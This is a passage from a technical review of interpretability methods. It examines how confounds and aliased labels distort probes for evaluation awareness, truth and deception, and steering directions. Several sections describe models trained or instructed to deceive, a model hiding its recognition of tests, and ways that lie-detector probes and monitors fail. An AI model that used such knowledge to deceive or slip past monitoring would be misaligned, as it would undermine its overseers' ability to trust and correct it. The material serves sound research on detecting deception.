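With only four models, one unusual score can produce a strong correlation. The −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model's high score, since the other three scores are nearly equal. But the trends are not just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël computed them on separate halves of the prompts, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78. Positive and negative trends also both appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although 67% and 83% of the pairs of framings, respectively, gave a positive trend. A researcher who picks one pair is therefore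 more likely to find that larger models score higher, but could easily find the opposite.

Both published correlations lie within the range for Qwen2.5, so different wording could explain why the studies disagree, but so could their different models. The positive result held after the only correction Noël could apply, for choosing the best layer, which lowered its correlation from 0.60 to 0.56. Two of the released score files also appear to have their layers and test items swapped, and the sign of one published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

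### How many framings are enough?

Noël treats the probe score as a measurement and asks how much of the difference between models' scores reflects the models themselves. With k framing pairs and n sets of test items, the share is

reliability = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(r)/(kn))

Here σ²(m) is the variance between the models' average scores, σ²(mf) is the variance that arises because different framings favour different models, σ²(mi) is the variance that arises because different test items favour different models, and σ²(r) is the remaining variance.

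In the Qwen2.5 models, the model-by-framing variance, σ²(mf), was 13 times the model-by-item variance, σ²(mi), and differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance. Reliability was 0.018 with one framing pair and one set of items. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. Most studies, however, score only one framing on many items.

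The figures depend on the model. In OLMo-2, reliability with a single framing pair was 0.26, and about ten pairs would raise it to the conventional standard of 0.80. In Qwen2.5, no number of framing pairs would reach 0.80 without more test items.

Choices that papers rarely report also affect the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in details such as how the prompt file marked line breaks and which tokens went into the average. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single factor.

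### What a meaningless direction can score

The usual measure also has a misleading baseline. An experimenter who can choose among 30 layers and count reversed rankings as successes will usually score well away from 0.5 with any direction. Nguyen and colleagues scored their random direction only at the layer where their real probe did best, so it didn't have this advantage.

Noël's control resembles the random labels of Hewitt and Liang. Manek's directions come from the same questions with opposite answers, so each question i gives two activations, a(i) and b(i). The control decides at random which of the two counts as the test:

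d = (1/n) Σ s(i) (a(i) − b(i)), where each s(i) is randomly +1 or −1

If every s(i) were +1, this would be the original difference of means. With random signs, the texts and the kind of difference stay the same, but the difference no longer has a consistent meaning.

On the SAD prompts, such directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. The range covers two ways of formatting the prompts, because Manek's code contained both and did not record which one produced the results. One model clearly beat the control with the first format and two others did with the second, but none did with both.

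The control can score so well because the two classes of SAD prompts differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction partly separates them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that these directions represent being tested, but they do not show that the models lack such a representation.

### When the model goes by format too

A model may itself use a prompt's layout to recognise a test. Like "not" in the contradiction task, format would then be both a confound and a cue that a good probe should follow whenever the model does. Small models seem to rely heavily on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), formatting or artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons for calling something a test among models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% among models near 12 billion.

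This changes what we can conclude from Devbunova's 94.5%. The labels record where each request came from, but Llama may have classified the rewritten requests as tests. If so, the standard probe could have matched Llama's classification even when it got a request's origin wrong.

Checking this requires labels based on the model's own response. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the MMLU figure fell to 0.1%, so the symbol does not simply mark multiple-choice questions.

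Labels of this kind can greatly change how well a probe appears to perform. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a direction based on 16 pairs of prompts that described the model as talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models tested. The training pairs left little room for differences in format, but the test compared real user requests with questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so differences in format and source could still have produced the score.

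Donnelly and colleagues used a direction built the same way to predict whether § would appear. Just before the model began reasoning, its AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49 on three data sets and 0.93 on the fourth, BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted § with an AUC of 0.97. At the start of the reasoning, the direction's AUC on BBH was only 0.43.

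The best of the ten linear probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried had a median AUC of 0.66 across the four data sets. They built all ten on the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have moved the relevant direction. The result also comes from a single trained model. Even so, a direction that separates benchmarks from user requests can evidently fail to predict when a model treats something as a test.

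### Removing a confound from the activations

When experimenters can't change the prompts, they sometimes try to remove a confound from the activations instead. Residualising predicts each activation from the confounds by linear regression and keeps only the prediction errors, or residuals:

R = H − F(FᵀF + λI)⁻¹FᵀH

H contains one activation per row, and F contains the confounds for the same texts. The constant λ limits the size of the regression weights, and λ = 0 gives ordinary regression. The experimenter then trains a new probe on the residuals R. If this probe still succeeds, its success does not come from anything the confounds predict linearly.

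Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used this method to test whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction (drawing a necessary conclusion), ARC for induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then looked for other explanations in four stages:

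| Stage | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark from the activations | 100% | 33.3% |
| Predict the reasoning type from the number of answer options | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Predict the reasoning type among four-option problems only | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Predict the reasoning type from the residuals | about 33.5% | 33.3% |

The confounds in the last stage were the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation between the types and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

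The second figure, 33.3%, is oddly low. Only αNLI has two answer options, so a classifier given the number of options can identify all αNLI problems and only has to guess between the other two benchmarks. It should be right about 67% of the time. This doesn't affect the main argument, since the number of options would then be a more useful cue than Sahoo and colleagues reported.

The last stage has a more serious problem. Sahoo and colleagues assigned the reasoning types by benchmark, so every LogiQA problem counts as deduction, every ARC problem as induction and every αNLI problem as abduction. Because the benchmark fully determines the label, removing everything that the benchmark predicts must also remove everything that could help a linear probe, whether or not the model represents types of reasoning.

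### Why the result had to be chance

Suppose the activations were single numbers: 4, 5 and 6 for three deduction problems, and 0, 1 and 2 for three induction problems. If F records the benchmark, ordinary regression predicts each group's average, which is 5 for deduction and 1 for induction. The residuals are then −1, 0 and 1 in both groups, so no probe can tell the groups apart. The regression removes the original gap of 4 whether it came from reasoning or from layout.

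The same holds for real activations. With λ = 0, regression residuals always average zero within each category that F records. Benchmark and reasoning type coincide, so the residuals also average zero within each type, and the difference of means between any two types is zero.

Logistic regression cannot do better. Take a probe that separates one type from the rest, and let y(i) be 1 for that type and 0 otherwise. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every text the same probability p, the share of texts with y = 1. At that point, the gradient of the training error, which shows how the error responds to small changes in the weights, is

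Σ (p − y(i)) r(i) = p Σ r(i) − Σ r(i) over texts with y(i) = 1

where r(i) is the residual for text i. Both sums on the right are zero, so the gradient is zero. The error of a logistic regression has no local minimum other than its overall minimum, so zero weights are the best solution. The probe has learned nothing, and the same reasoning applies to three types at once. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, in which λ is above zero and a trace of the original difference remains. That and the split into training and test data could account for small departures from 33.3%.

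The drop from 100% to chance therefore doesn't show whether Qwen3-14B represents types of reasoning. The first stage is more informative. A probe for benchmark and a probe for reasoning type are the same probe, so the original 100% was never evidence for reasoning types in particular. Devbunova's paired data have the same weakness. Residualising them on the source collection would reduce the paired probe to chance, even if it had learned to recognise tests.

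Sahoo and colleagues also looked for different reasoning in the model's written solutions. They matched each solution to the most similar of three descriptions, and the match agreed with the intended type 42.5% of the time. They treat this as only marginally above the 33.3% expected from guessing, but with several hundred solutions the gap is too large to be random variation. It could still come from differences in topic between the benchmarks.

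### Partial overlap and over-correction

Residualising can be informative when the concept varies within the groups that the confound defines. Barenholtz removed each place's country from Llama-2's activations, and a probe could still use the residuals to predict where a place lay within its country. The concept did not vary within any of Sahoo and colleagues' benchmarks, because all the problems in each one had the same label.

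Residualising also removes part of the concept when the concept and the confound only partly overlap. In the noisy two-coordinate example from earlier, a probe that used only the concept was right 84% of the time. After residualising on the surface property, the best linear probe would be right 75% of the time if the concept and the property agreed in 75% of the texts, 62% if they agreed in 90%, and 50% if they always agreed. The activations encode the concept equally well in all three cases. A fall in accuracy after residualising may therefore reflect how often the concept and the confound agree in the data, rather than how much the original probe relied on the confound.

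The method can also remove too little, because it gives the groups the same average activation but not the same spread. A nonlinear probe might still identify the benchmark from that spread.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may have removed genuine signal and suggest using only the number of options and response length as confounds. The result would then no longer be fixed in advance, but a probe could still succeed by detecting each benchmark's vocabulary and topics. They also propose probing for subtypes of reasoning within a single benchmark, which would be a much better test, provided the subtypes did not also differ in topic or wording.

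## Truth and lie probes: when the label always coincides with something else

Every LogiQA problem counted as deduction, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a probe for deduction from a probe for LogiQA. Probes for truth and lying often have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Researchers train them on true and false statements, or on honest and dishonest answers, and hope to catch models that say things they know to be false. But in most training sets, the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the one that fits the beliefs of the model's persona (the character it is playing, by default a helpful assistant).

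Two properties are aliased if they coincide in every example. No result on such data can show which of them a probe detects. The table starts with two ordinary training examples, in which four properties are aliased, and adds three that would separate them:

| Example | True | Obeys the prompt | Likely text | Persona believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: asked for a fact, the model says Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
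| Training: asked for a fact, the model says Paris is in Japan | no | no | no | no |
| Added: a true answer in very odd wording | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Added: a true answer in a format the prompt forbids | yes | no | no | yes |
| Added: a true answer from a persona that believes the opposite | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a probe counts each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, multiplies the four columns by weights t, o, l and b, and calls an answer true if the sum is positive. It classifies both training examples correctly whenever

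t + o + l + b > 0

The weights could all be on truth or all on obedience. A million more examples of the same kind would only repeat this condition. The added examples impose new ones:

- odd wording: t + o − l + b > 0
- forbidden format: t − o − l + b > 0
- disagreeing persona: t + o + l − b > 0

Adding the last two inequalities gives 2t > 0, so a probe that gets both cases right must put positive weight on truth. The oddly worded answer separates obedience from likelihood, which would otherwise coincide in every case.

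The other weights don't have to be zero; for example, t = 1, o = 0.6, l = 0.2 and b = 0.5 satisfy every condition. Removing the other properties from a difference of means would require a crossed design, which would remove only the properties someone thought to include in the table.

### Which property wins?

As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the property with the larger effect on the activations tends to win. Suppose property A adds a vector u to the activation when it is present and subtracts u when it is absent, and B does the same with v. If A and B always coincide in training, the class means are u + v and −(u + v), so the difference of means is θ = 2(u + v). A new text with A but without B has the activation u − v, and its score is

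θ·(u − v) = 2(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)

The score is positive if u is longer than v, in which case the probe follows A. Otherwise it follows B.

Researchers tested which of two coinciding properties a classifier learns, using the small open model Qwen3-1.7B and 37 properties of text, including language, tone, capital letters and lying. For each pair, they trained classifiers on texts in which the two properties coincided, then tested them on texts in which the properties conflicted. For instance, after they fine-tuned the model to separate Spanish code from English prose, it sorted English code and Spanish prose by language.

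They could summarise each property by one number, its feature strength. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts which property wins and by how much. For probes, this predicted the right winner in 96.5% of pairs that were not used to calculate the strengths. Strength also closely followed the size of a property's effect on the average activation, as the formula implies. The researchers expect at least one of their many conclusions to be wrong, but they are fairly confident in the overall picture.

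Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest properties, which is a problem for lie detection. Making every sentence of a passage false barely affected the probes. If the lies in a training set also differ from the honest answers in style, a probe will probably learn the style.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

One early method tried to find truth without any labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in 2023, turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It then looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two texts behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. For each question, the probe should minimise

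(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero. The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training would find it.

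"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that unsupervised probes often learn an irrelevant feature instead of the intended one. The experiments used film reviews with a question about sentiment, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Without these words, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The other two methods and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts by the added word.

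A more realistic distractor had the same effect. When each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment, Alice answered example questions correctly unless they were about companies, and explained that she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, but when it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the same kind of wrong answer that she had given in the examples. The other two methods mostly still gave the right answer.

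Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the explicit version, a probe could just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text. The probes may therefore not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

Logistic regression trained on the correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The added words were random, so they did not coincide with the labels, and the labels were enough to rule them out. But labels cannot distinguish truth from a property that coincides with it throughout the training data.

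### True XOR something else

The banana result puzzled some researchers. To follow the added word, a CCS probe has to output 1 when "Shed" goes with "positive" or "Banana" goes with "negative", and 0 for the other two combinations. A linear probe can't do this using separate representations of the word and the answer, so the activations must also encode their combination linearly.

Combinations of this kind are called XOR ("exclusive or"). A XOR B is true if exactly one of A and B is true. Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested in an online discussion that language models often encode XORs linearly, even when they have no obvious use for them. Marks (2024) tried to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but ended up agreeing. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not". Probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected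 almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although this information has no apparent use to the model.

An XOR can coincide with the label even when no other feature varies with it. Suppose every training statement is affirmative. "True" and "true XOR negated" then agree on every example, so the probe learns both, but they always disagree on negated statements. If u is the vector for truth and x the vector for the XOR, the gap between true and false statements is proportional to ‖u‖² + ‖x‖² on affirmative statements and ‖u‖² − ‖x‖² on negated ones. If the vectors are equally long, the probe falls to chance on negated statements. If x is half as long as u, the gap is 60% of its size on affirmative statements, which may still be enough to tell true from false.

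Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that existing truth probes failed to generalise to negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that flips under negation. The second direction is equivalent to "true XOR negated". Training on both affirmative and negated statements separated the two directions.

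Probes usually keep working when a feature that was constant in the training data changes. If models encoded every XOR as strongly as the original properties, any such change would make probes fail. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, and that the XOR of "Alice" and "not" varied much less in the activations than either word did.

The baseline in these experiments is 75% accuracy, not 50%, because a probe for "A or B" is right about A XOR B in three of the four combinations. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one researcher who tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model reached at most 75%. Another asked why some of Marks's probes on a network with shuffled weights scored well below 50%. This probably happened because he split a small, balanced data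 set into training and test parts. If statements about India are more often true in the training part, they must be more often false in the test part, so a probe that learned to associate India with truth does worse than guessing.

### A game with an ally and a rival

Deception probes have also scored below chance. Two groups have reported average AUCs of about 0.37, one after reinforcement learning and the other when prompts told models to deceive. One might suspect that such a model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

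*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that aliasing can produce the same result. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot predict the bit from the letter alone.

Suppose we train a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in all of them, so a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would have the same labels, the same weights and the same scores. On rival trials the two are opposites. Let a be the probe's AUC for truth there. For the prescribed answer, the positive trials are the ones with bit 0 instead of bit 1, which reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative trial:

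AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − a

Because the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are opposites here, an AUC of 0.006 for truth is the same result as an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model represents.

The remedy is to train on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label. The table gives AUCs for truth at the last layer, always on rival trials that the probe had not seen:

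| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same reward but different training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

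The third model gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would have scored near 0 on this model, and one that followed the model's actual answer would have scored near 0.5. The probe's score of 0.815 suggests that it mostly picked up the truth. So a probe can still follow the right property despite aliasing, depending on the model and the training procedure.

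The perfect scores in the last column show that a probe can still decode the true bit from models that lie about it. The mixed training set was also twice as large, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. They also do not show that the model "knows" the truth in any rich sense. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. The bit is also, by definition, the XOR of the prescribed answer and whether the user is a rival, so a probe would be able to recover the truth from a model that encodes such XORs by accident.

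Jayabahu partly addressed the copying problem with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the bit was stated, the probe reached 1.000 by layer 4, so in the harder version it was probably not detecting a copied bit. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so the most interesting case remains untested.

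### Refitting a probe or freezing it

Researchers who compare several models or prompts have to decide whether to train a new probe for each. If the label always coincides with another property in the training data, each new probe can learn a different property, and the difference then looks like a change in the model.

Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. A truth probe trained on ally trials under one wording kept an AUC of at least 0.875 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted for each wording had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. For one wording, the original and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual held-out test could not distinguish them, but their AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080.

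Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe trained on stated bits to one model that had to infer the bit, it fell to 0.282, though refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, and a refitted probe tests whether any direction does, so it makes sense to report both.

### Told to lie, or lying?

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, with the instruction as the label. How closely this matches actual lying depends on how often the model obeys. If it lies with probability d(h) when told to be honest and d(d) when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree in a share

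γ = ½[(1 − d(h)) + d(d)]

of the cases. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B always obeyed one such pair of instructions, so γ was 1 and the labels were aliased. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, which gives 0.785. The disagreements are what make it possible to test which label a probe follows, so a less obedient model is more informative here.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared probes for instructed deception with probes for spontaneous deception, in which Llama-3.1-70B had an incentive to deceive but was not told to. The labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, while those for spontaneous deception came from another language model's judgment of the answers. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception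 had an AUC of at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

The gap was much wider when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed deception correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. We would expect this if the probes partly detected the instruction, but spontaneous deception may also be subtler. Luikham considers both explanations.

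### Stress tests for lie detectors

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to separate truth from the properties that usually coincide with it. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's default answer, even if the persona believed it.

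In this data set the system prompt gives away the label, because every false answer comes from a persona. So they also placed both answers after the persona's prompt, as if the flat-earther had given the assistant's answer too. Three smaller tests then set truth against one suspected confound each:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a series of questions about numbers in which the model earns points for wrong answers and mostly gives them. The next wrong answer is then more probable than the right one.
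- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and for the one that von Klinski and colleagues built in response:

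| What the probe learned from | Answers under their own prompts | Both under the persona's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
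| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes score well in the first column, but they all rank wrong answers that follow the instruction above right answers that don't. The second probe is an extreme case because every statement in its training set is true, so only the instruction varies.

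The fifth probe had by far the largest training set, with almost 130,000 replies, but the worst compliance score in the table, so more data of the same kind did not help. Yet the same data produced a compliance score of 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B, so which of the coinciding properties the probe learns also depends on the model.

The drop between the first two columns might have come from putting answers in a context where the model would not have given them. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the *assistant's* prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991, so unnatural contexts alone don't explain its failure.

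The new probe's training data combine the same kind of simple facts used for the first probe in the table with questions where an instruction conflicts with the truth. One asks whether oxygen has the symbol O after an instruction to answer "No" to everything. The data include both answers and label "Yes" as truthful. In these conflict examples, the truthful answer is neither the obedient one nor the likely one, as in the forbidden-format row of the first table.

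In the ablations, an older version of the facts probe, which read the last token of each statement, scored 0.628 on the personas' answers under their own prompts. Reading the marker at the end of the turn instead raised this to 0.900, and putting the facts into a chat made no further difference. Adding the forced wrong answers raised it to 0.980. Most of the improvement on the personas therefore came from changing where the probe read, not from using forced answers to separate the confounds. On the compliance test, most of the improvement came from the forced answers, which raised the score to 1.000 after it had stayed below 0.17 with the earlier changes.

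The new probe also performed well on two Gemma models, with averages of at least 0.900 on the persona data. It did worst on personas from fictional worlds. For a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 27B, the AUC was 0.693 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

### What would a probe that passes all the tests establish?

A probe that passes these tests can't be relying only on obedience, likelihood or the persona's stated belief, at least in cases like those tested. This is better evidence than a high AUC on ordinary data, and it would be reasonable to prefer such a probe as a monitor. Passing gives less support to the claim that the direction represents truth, because a probe can pass every test and still be partly influenced by each confound, as the weights in the first example show.

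A probe can pass all three tests and still fail on other data. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The probe must have responded to some other property, which nobody has identified yet.

In the persona data, "true" still always coincides with "what the assistant would normally say". Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately discarded every question the assistant got wrong, because they wanted to detect departures from the model's default beliefs. This overlap is fine for catching lies, but it gives no reason to think the probe could correct the model's honest mistakes. Testing that would require questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

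Human error creates a similar problem because people supply the labels. Wherever the labels are correct, "true" coincides with "what well-informed people believe." Researchers can separate the two using misconceptions that have since been overturned, but not on questions that nobody can answer yet, where a truth probe would be most useful.

Finally, Jayabahu's remedy of adding examples requires labelled cases of the model deceiving someone, which a developer doesn't have if the model has never been caught lying. The developer could instead instruct the model to give wrong answers, but Luikham's results suggest that probes trained on instructed deception can miss much of the spontaneous kind.

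## Labels the model can read: relabelling a direction and leaving stimuli unlabelled

Only the experimenter sees the labels used to train a truth probe. In many other experiments, the model can also read a label, because the prompt names the state, option or score being studied. The model may then respond to that name even if the direction has no effect.

Suppose an experimenter steers a model along a supposed "boredom" direction and tells it that it may leave a boring task whenever it likes. If the model leaves, the direction may have caused this, but the word "boring" may have been enough. We can separate the two by changing one at a time. A relabelling control keeps the direction and changes the name, for example by calling the task "task 7". The reverse control keeps the word "boring" and steers along some other direction. Together they have four possible outcomes:

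| | Same label, new direction: the effect remains | Same label, new direction: the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, new label: the effect remains | Either one is enough, or neither matters | The direction produces the effect |
| Same direction, new label: the effect disappears | The label produces the effect | The effect needs both |

If the effect persists when each change is made alone, the experimenter has to change the direction and the label together. If the model still leaves the task, it may do so under any steering, or even without steering. If each change alone removes the effect, the direction may have made the model more sensitive to the word "boring", which is a weaker finding than a direction for boredom.

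If the word "boring" alone makes the model leave in 95% of conversations, steering can add at most five percentage points, so a real effect of the direction would be hard to see. Replacement names also have their own associations, so experimenters should draw them at random. The strictest version of the comparison is an unlabelled condition, in which the model reads nothing that names or describes the concept.

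### When a direction follows the letter of an answer

In a multiple-choice test, the letter of each option is also a label. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank to examine how the letter influences steering. NormBank is a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef.

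They gave four open models such scenarios with the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. They then subtracted the mean activation for taboo scenarios from the mean for expected ones to get a direction for "expected". But "expected" always goes with C and "taboo" with A, and by the end of the prompt the model has read the options and is about to answer. The two sets of activations therefore differ in the coming letter as well as in the judgement, and this comparison can't separate the two.

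To separate them, Gao and colleagues kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the direction carries the judgement, steering should raise A relative to B. If it carries the letter, steering should raise C relative to A, as before. Let Δs be the change that steering causes in a letter's log-probability. The two effects are then

meaning effect = Δs(letter that now stands for the target) − Δs(letter that now stands for the source)

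letter effect = Δs(target's original letter) − Δs(source's original letter)

where the direction points from the source ("taboo") to the target ("expected"). The table averages over four models and three pairs of judgements, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length:

| Meaning of A / B / C | Meaning effect | Letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
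| taboo / expected / normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected / taboo / normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal / expected / taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

With the original letters, the two effects are equal by definition. Under every other assignment, the letter effect is larger.

Averaging over the table's six assignments also gives an estimate of how much meaning and answer letters each contribute. Every letter stands for every judgement equally often, so if the two influences simply add, a preference for letters cancels out of the average meaning effect, and vice versa. The average effects are 1.0 for meaning and 3.6 for letters, which add up to almost exactly the original 4.63. More than three quarters of the apparent steering towards a judgement was therefore steering towards an answer letter.

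### Letters, rows and models

That calculation lumps together the letter and its place on the page, since A was always in the first row. Gao and colleagues therefore crossed the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of names for the options (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which gave 108 conditions. They counted C, Z and 3 as the same "extraction index", meaning the same place in the series of names. The next table shows how strongly steering followed each property:

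| Model | Meaning | Index | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index mattered more than the row in every model, and more than meaning in every model except Qwen. But much of the effect depends on the particular letters A, B and C. In Gemma, the index effect was 3.36 with those letters, 0.28 with X, Y and Z, and 0.42 with numbers. So Gao and colleagues do not claim that the models represent an abstract "third option".

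The pattern was similar on MNLI, where the model classifies whether a premise entails a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the models, the letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five new assignments. This also held for three of the models individually, while Qwen again had a larger meaning effect every time.

On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions labelled bad, ok or good, meaning had a stronger effect than the letter under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the result depends on the task and the setting. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference. They steered about three quarters of the way through each model for NormBank and MNLI, but about halfway through Llama, Mistral and Gemma for Social Chemistry 101. When they steered at the halfway point on NormBank, meaning also had the stronger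 effect on average. They steered Qwen at the same layer throughout, but meaning had already had the stronger effect in Qwen on MNLI. So we can't yet attribute the reversal to the data set.

### The part of the direction that carries the letter

Gao and colleagues also located the letter effect within the NormBank directions. For each training prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores with respect to the activation. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases one letter's score relative to the other's. Between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of these gradients on new prompts.

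They then split each steering direction into the part inside this small subspace and the part outside it. The part inside contained 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of its letter effect, while the part outside contained the other 84.6% and kept only 1.0% of the effect.

The measurements don't support treating the larger part as a clean direction for social norms. Its meaning effect was only 0.006 on a probability scale, compared with 0.018 for the full direction. Taking the activation at the end of the scenario, before the model has seen any options, didn't help much either. The letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, but the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007. The models may represent the norm at that point in a form that this kind of steering doesn't reveal.

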